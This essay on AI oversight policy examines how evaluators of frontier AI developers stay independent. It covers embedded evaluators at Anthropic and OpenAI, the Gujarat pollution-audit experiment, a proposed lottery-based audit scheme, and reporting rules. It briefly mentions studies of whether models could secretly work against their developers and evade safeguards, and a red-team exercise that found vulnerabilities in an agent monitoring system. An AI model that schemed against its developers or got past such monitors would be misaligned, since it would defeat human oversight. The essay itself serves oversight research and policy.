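The threat of losing access can influence even honest and courageous testers. Suppose an institute tests four models a year from one developer and finds two serious flaws in each, which the developer fixes before release. Suppose also that a blunt public report would raise the chance of losing access for a year from 5% to 30%. On average, that increase would mean the institute finds two fewer of the eight flaws. An official who cares only about public safety might therefore tone the report down, unless she thinks the blunt version would do more good than fixing two flaws.

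If an evaluator regularly softens her reports to keep her access, the developer learns that it can get gentler reports without making a threat. Outsiders will find this hard to notice, since a softened report looks much like a report on a safer model. The developer has even more influence if it can replace one evaluator with another, because it can refuse access to the most critical one and still say that the model has had outside testing.

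Being agreeable may not protect a tester's access either. When the White House intervened in September, AISI could not have kept its access by writing more favorable reports.

### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive called on every frontier developer to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing access like an employee's (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). They would check whether a company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished product. Amodei committed Anthropic to this at once and compared the evaluators to the resident examiners at large banks. According to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same access.

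The companies then had to agree terms with the evaluators. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". But as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over publication, according to two anonymous sources cited in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express. The companies feared that evaluators would pass trade secrets to competitors. Anthropic said this account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports.

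Ten days later Anthropic announced much better terms for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Six METR employees now have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto what the six publish about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that METR's other researchers, some of whom work with Anthropic on different projects, can't see the embedded team's work.

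OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. The blogger thezvi describes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The table compares some of these terms with Anthropic's.

| Evaluator and host | What it examines | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices; no customer data, privileged legal material or model architecture | Its own conclusions, with narrow redactions |
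| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of one risk report | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI (six people for four months) | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would notice | Two reports, with redactions of confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI (six weeks) | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
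| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Some findings, though its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

METR, the fourth evaluator at OpenAI, will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards). METR had proposed a broader survey. thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall well short of Altman's promise, since the evaluators can't read the company's internal messages and can talk to only some of its staff. None of the evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which was the main job Amodei had in mind.

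Short visits can still be useful, because they let outsiders test internal systems they would never see if they only tested a finished model. In October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents and found several new vulnerabilities. A similar exercise at Anthropic in March had the same result.

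The weak point in both companies' arrangements is that the company chooses its evaluators. Anthropic named Faculty, a specialist AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for its work. Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, and a group of evaluators has published an open letter against such commercial ties. These ties are also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own conditions for evaluators, which Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado para auditar sus propios* (2026) lists as expertise, economic and operational independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish. METR is better placed to stay independent because it announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71m.

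A subtler problem with Anthropic's system of tiers is that the evaluators who most need its good opinion are also the ones whose reports it can block. Newer evaluators start with little access and need approval to publish, and Anthropic may promote them later. It has said that it will consider giving SecureBio more access after its current review. Anthropic does have a sensible reason to start slowly with people it doesn't know.

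Even METR's team can't block a company's decisions. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) points out that independent evaluators can look and warn, but the companies still decide. It suggests publishing how many decisions changed after someone challenged them. This would be a good test of whether embedded evaluators have influence, since a company could give a team excellent access and then ignore its advice.

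### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on who should choose and pay an auditor comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India that required its most polluting factories to commission a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a different arrangement together with the state's pollution regulator.

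The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. The researchers randomly selected 233 of them for new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules changed several things at once:

- the plant no longer chose its auditor, because the researchers assigned one at random;
- a central pool paid every auditor the same fixed fee;
- independent engineers returned to about a fifth of the sites to repeat the measurements;
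- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings had been accurate.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit on airborne particles, when 59% actually did. A suspicious number of their readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied.

Plants under the new rules then cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from the regulator.

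Auditors who worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more honestly under the new ones. This fits Makkai and Braithwaite's view that capture depends on the situation more than on the person. The dishonest audits were a rational response to customers who could switch auditors.

The experiment can't show which change mattered most, because the selected plants got all of them at once. If auditors had been randomly assigned but no one had repeated their measurements, they might have been independent but lazy. The regulator could also close a plant, so an honest report had consequences. An honest audit of an AI developer might change much less if no official could act on it.

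The White House accord leaves companies to choose and pay their own auditors, as Gujarat's plants did under the old rules.

### A scheme for six AI developers

Gujarat's rules would need some changes to work for AI. A pollution auditor can visit a factory, measure what comes out of the chimney and leave. An AI evaluator may need months to understand how a developer trains and monitors its models, so a new team for every audit would waste much of what the last one had learned. One possible scheme for six developers would work as follows:

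1. A public body accredits evaluation teams and excludes any with shares in a developer or other business with one.
2. It draws lots to decide which team goes to which developer. Each team has six people, like METR's at Anthropic, and stays for two years.
3. A compulsory levy pays every team the same fee, with a bonus for accuracy.
4. A separate checking team spends two months a year at each developer, repeating a random sample of the resident team's work.

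The six resident teams would need 36 people. The checking team would spend all 12 months on its visits and would need another six. If each of these 42 people costs $1m a year, Thomas's estimate for a good AI engineer, the scheme would cost $42m a year, or $7m per developer. The levy on computing power in the earlier example would raise at least $200m, so money would not be the main obstacle.

The repeat checks have to be frequent enough to deter favours. Suppose a team could gain $1m in future work by leaving out an embarrassing finding, but would lose $6m if the public body discovered this and withdrew its accreditation. If the checkers repeat a fifth of the work and always notice an omission, the expected loss is $1.2m, which outweighs the gain. If they notice only half of the omissions in the work they repeat, the expected loss falls to $0.6m, and they would have to repeat more than a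 third of the work for it to exceed the gain.

Omissions are harder to notice in AI than in pollution control. A second team can rerun a test on the same saved version of a model, or reread the same records of what an agent did. But Apollo is also assessing whether OpenAI's training gave its models an incentive to subvert their developers, and no instrument can measure that. Two honest teams could reach different conclusions on such questions, and a bonus for agreement would only encourage them to give cautious ones. The bonus should instead depend on work that someone can check. For example, the checking team could hide ten invented incidents in a developer's records and count how many the resident team finds.

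According to The Indian Express, the companies have discussed barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Resident teams on two-year stays would also meet that condition, though each would know little about how its developer compares with others. The checkers would see all six developers and could identify what was unusual, but they would need the strictest confidentiality rules and a long cooling-off period before joining any developer.

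The scheme's biggest problem is the shortage of qualified people. It needs seven teams of six. The announced arrangements include two embedded teams of that size, METR's at Anthropic and Apollo's at OpenAI, and Apollo's is due to stay for only four months. Tom's Guide repeats a documentary's figure of fewer than 200 people working specifically on AI safety. That seems low, since AISI alone has more than 100 technical staff, but even a much larger number would include many people who work for the developers.

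Drawing lots also requires spare teams. If only six teams qualify for six developers, the public body can't dismiss a team that does poor work without leaving a developer unsupervised, and the teams will know it. A developer could make matters worse by offering jobs to the best evaluators.

The scheme could begin with resident teams at three developers, chosen by lot, and visits from the checking team to all six. That would take 24 people instead of 42. The public body could add the other three teams as it trained more staff, perhaps by placing junior engineers with experienced evaluators. Three developers would get lighter supervision at first, but that seems better than accrediting consultants who can't tell when a model is hiding something, because a bad audit could reassure the public without making anyone safer.

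### Making access a legal right

If the law guarantees access, as the AI Act does for the European Commission, evaluators don't have to treat it as a favour and developers are less likely to read a request as an accusation. A useful right of access would cover models that a company uses only internally, versions without the usual safeguards, records of incidents and private interviews with staff. The law should also set deadlines, because a developer could otherwise delay access until the model was already on sale.

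Britain would find such a right harder to enforce. Parliament could bar a developer from selling a model in Britain until AISI had tested it. But if the American government blocked exports of the model, as it did with Anthropic's in June, the developer could not obey both governments, and Britain would probably lose the model as well as the test. A British law would help AISI more against a reluctant company than against the White House, so Britain would still need an agreement with Washington.

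Illinois's SB 315 instead requires independent audits of large developers from 2028. Anthropic supported it, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Because the law requires the audits, a developer can't stop having them after a bad one. However, an auditor with no shares in a developer may still want it to renew the contract. If developers choose and pay the auditors, Illinois could get the same kind of reports that Gujarat got under its old rules. Assigning auditors at random and paying them from a shared fund would do more for independence than having them declare that they have no conflicts of interest. The delay until 2028 at least allows time to train auditors.

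Developers may accept compulsory access for evaluators and auditors more readily than one might expect. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposed that legislation include both auditing and embedded evaluators. A company that already voluntarily admits evaluators gains if its competitors have to do the same. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that banking supervision also began by agreement before the law made it binding.

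If the law requires companies to give evaluators access, they may provide only the legal minimum, so the law should leave evaluators free to negotiate for more. Anthropic's arrangement with METR goes further in some respects than most legislatures would probably be willing to require, and a badly written law could give the company an excuse to cut it back.

### Reporting incidents without fear

Evaluators can't watch everything, so they also depend on developers to report their own incidents. Suppose a developer that reports an incident pays a $20m penalty, while one that stays silent has a 30% chance of being caught and paying $50m. Silence costs $15m on average, which is less than reporting. If the regulator cuts the penalty for prompt reports to $5m, reporting becomes cheaper.

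Better detection has a similar effect. If resident evaluators raise the chance of discovery to 50%, staying silent costs the developer $25m on average, so it reports even without a discount. A regulator that is likely to discover incidents anyway can therefore offer a smaller discount.

California's SB 53 gives reports of critical incidents more limited protection by exempting them from public records requests. The reports are therefore less likely to embarrass the company or help criminals, but the attorney general can still use them against the company. Pilots get stronger protection because their reports go to an agency that can't punish them. Reports of AI incidents could similarly go to a testing body, which would pass on urgent dangers and lessons but not the reporter's name. The protection should not cover concealment, recklessness or incidents that seriously hurt someone. Otherwise,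 a developer could gain immunity by reporting quickly, and the regulator would look captured even if it wasn't.

### Employees who talk to evaluators

Employees often know what an evaluator should ask for. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed OpenAI dismissed them over how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a reposted CNBC story. OpenAI disputed this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. That fear could make an embedded evaluator much less effective, whoever is right about the dismissals.

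OpenAI's terms also bar Apollo from publishing information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This prevents Apollo from reporting rumours as fact, but it also lets OpenAI withhold confirmation of something true. Apollo can tell readers when OpenAI has refused to confirm something.

SB 53 protects safety staff who report serious dangers to the attorney general, federal authorities or colleagues with the authority to investigate. It also requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal channel. But it doesn't protect staff who report to a private evaluator, even one who works in the company's offices. Legislators could close this gap by treating a conversation with an accredited evaluator as a protected disclosure. They could also guarantee private interviews, which METR proposed in October. The protection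 should cover safety information but not, for example, a model's full design, because otherwise companies would have good reason to keep evaluators away from their engineers.

These channels make an evaluator less dependent on what managers choose to show. They may also make managers more guarded, particularly if one employee's complaint becomes a public accusation before anyone has checked it. An evaluator can avoid some of that guardedness by using a tip to decide where to look, then basing its conclusions on what it finds there.

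### A right to reply, without a veto

Developers have a fair claim to see a report before the public does. Evaluators make mistakes, and a developer that first learns of one from a newspaper will trust them less. A right of reply could give the developer two weeks to correct facts and identify dangerous details, and require the evaluator to publish the developer's response with the report. If the developer missed the deadline, the evaluator would still be free to publish.

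The private stage is also when a developer can most easily press for softer wording. Evaluators should therefore publish a list of the changes the developer requested and say which ones they accepted. The developer could still ask for corrections, but the public would see its requests.

Redactions need a separate rule. Under Anthropic's agreement with METR, the company decides whether a passage falls into one of the agreed categories for redaction. If METR disagrees, it can only object publicly, without revealing what the passage said, so readers cannot tell which side is being reasonable. A judge or an official with the right security clearance could read the passage and rule on the redaction within a few days. The company would keep its real secrets, and METR would not have to choose between accepting a bad redaction and publicly quarreling with the company whose office it works in.
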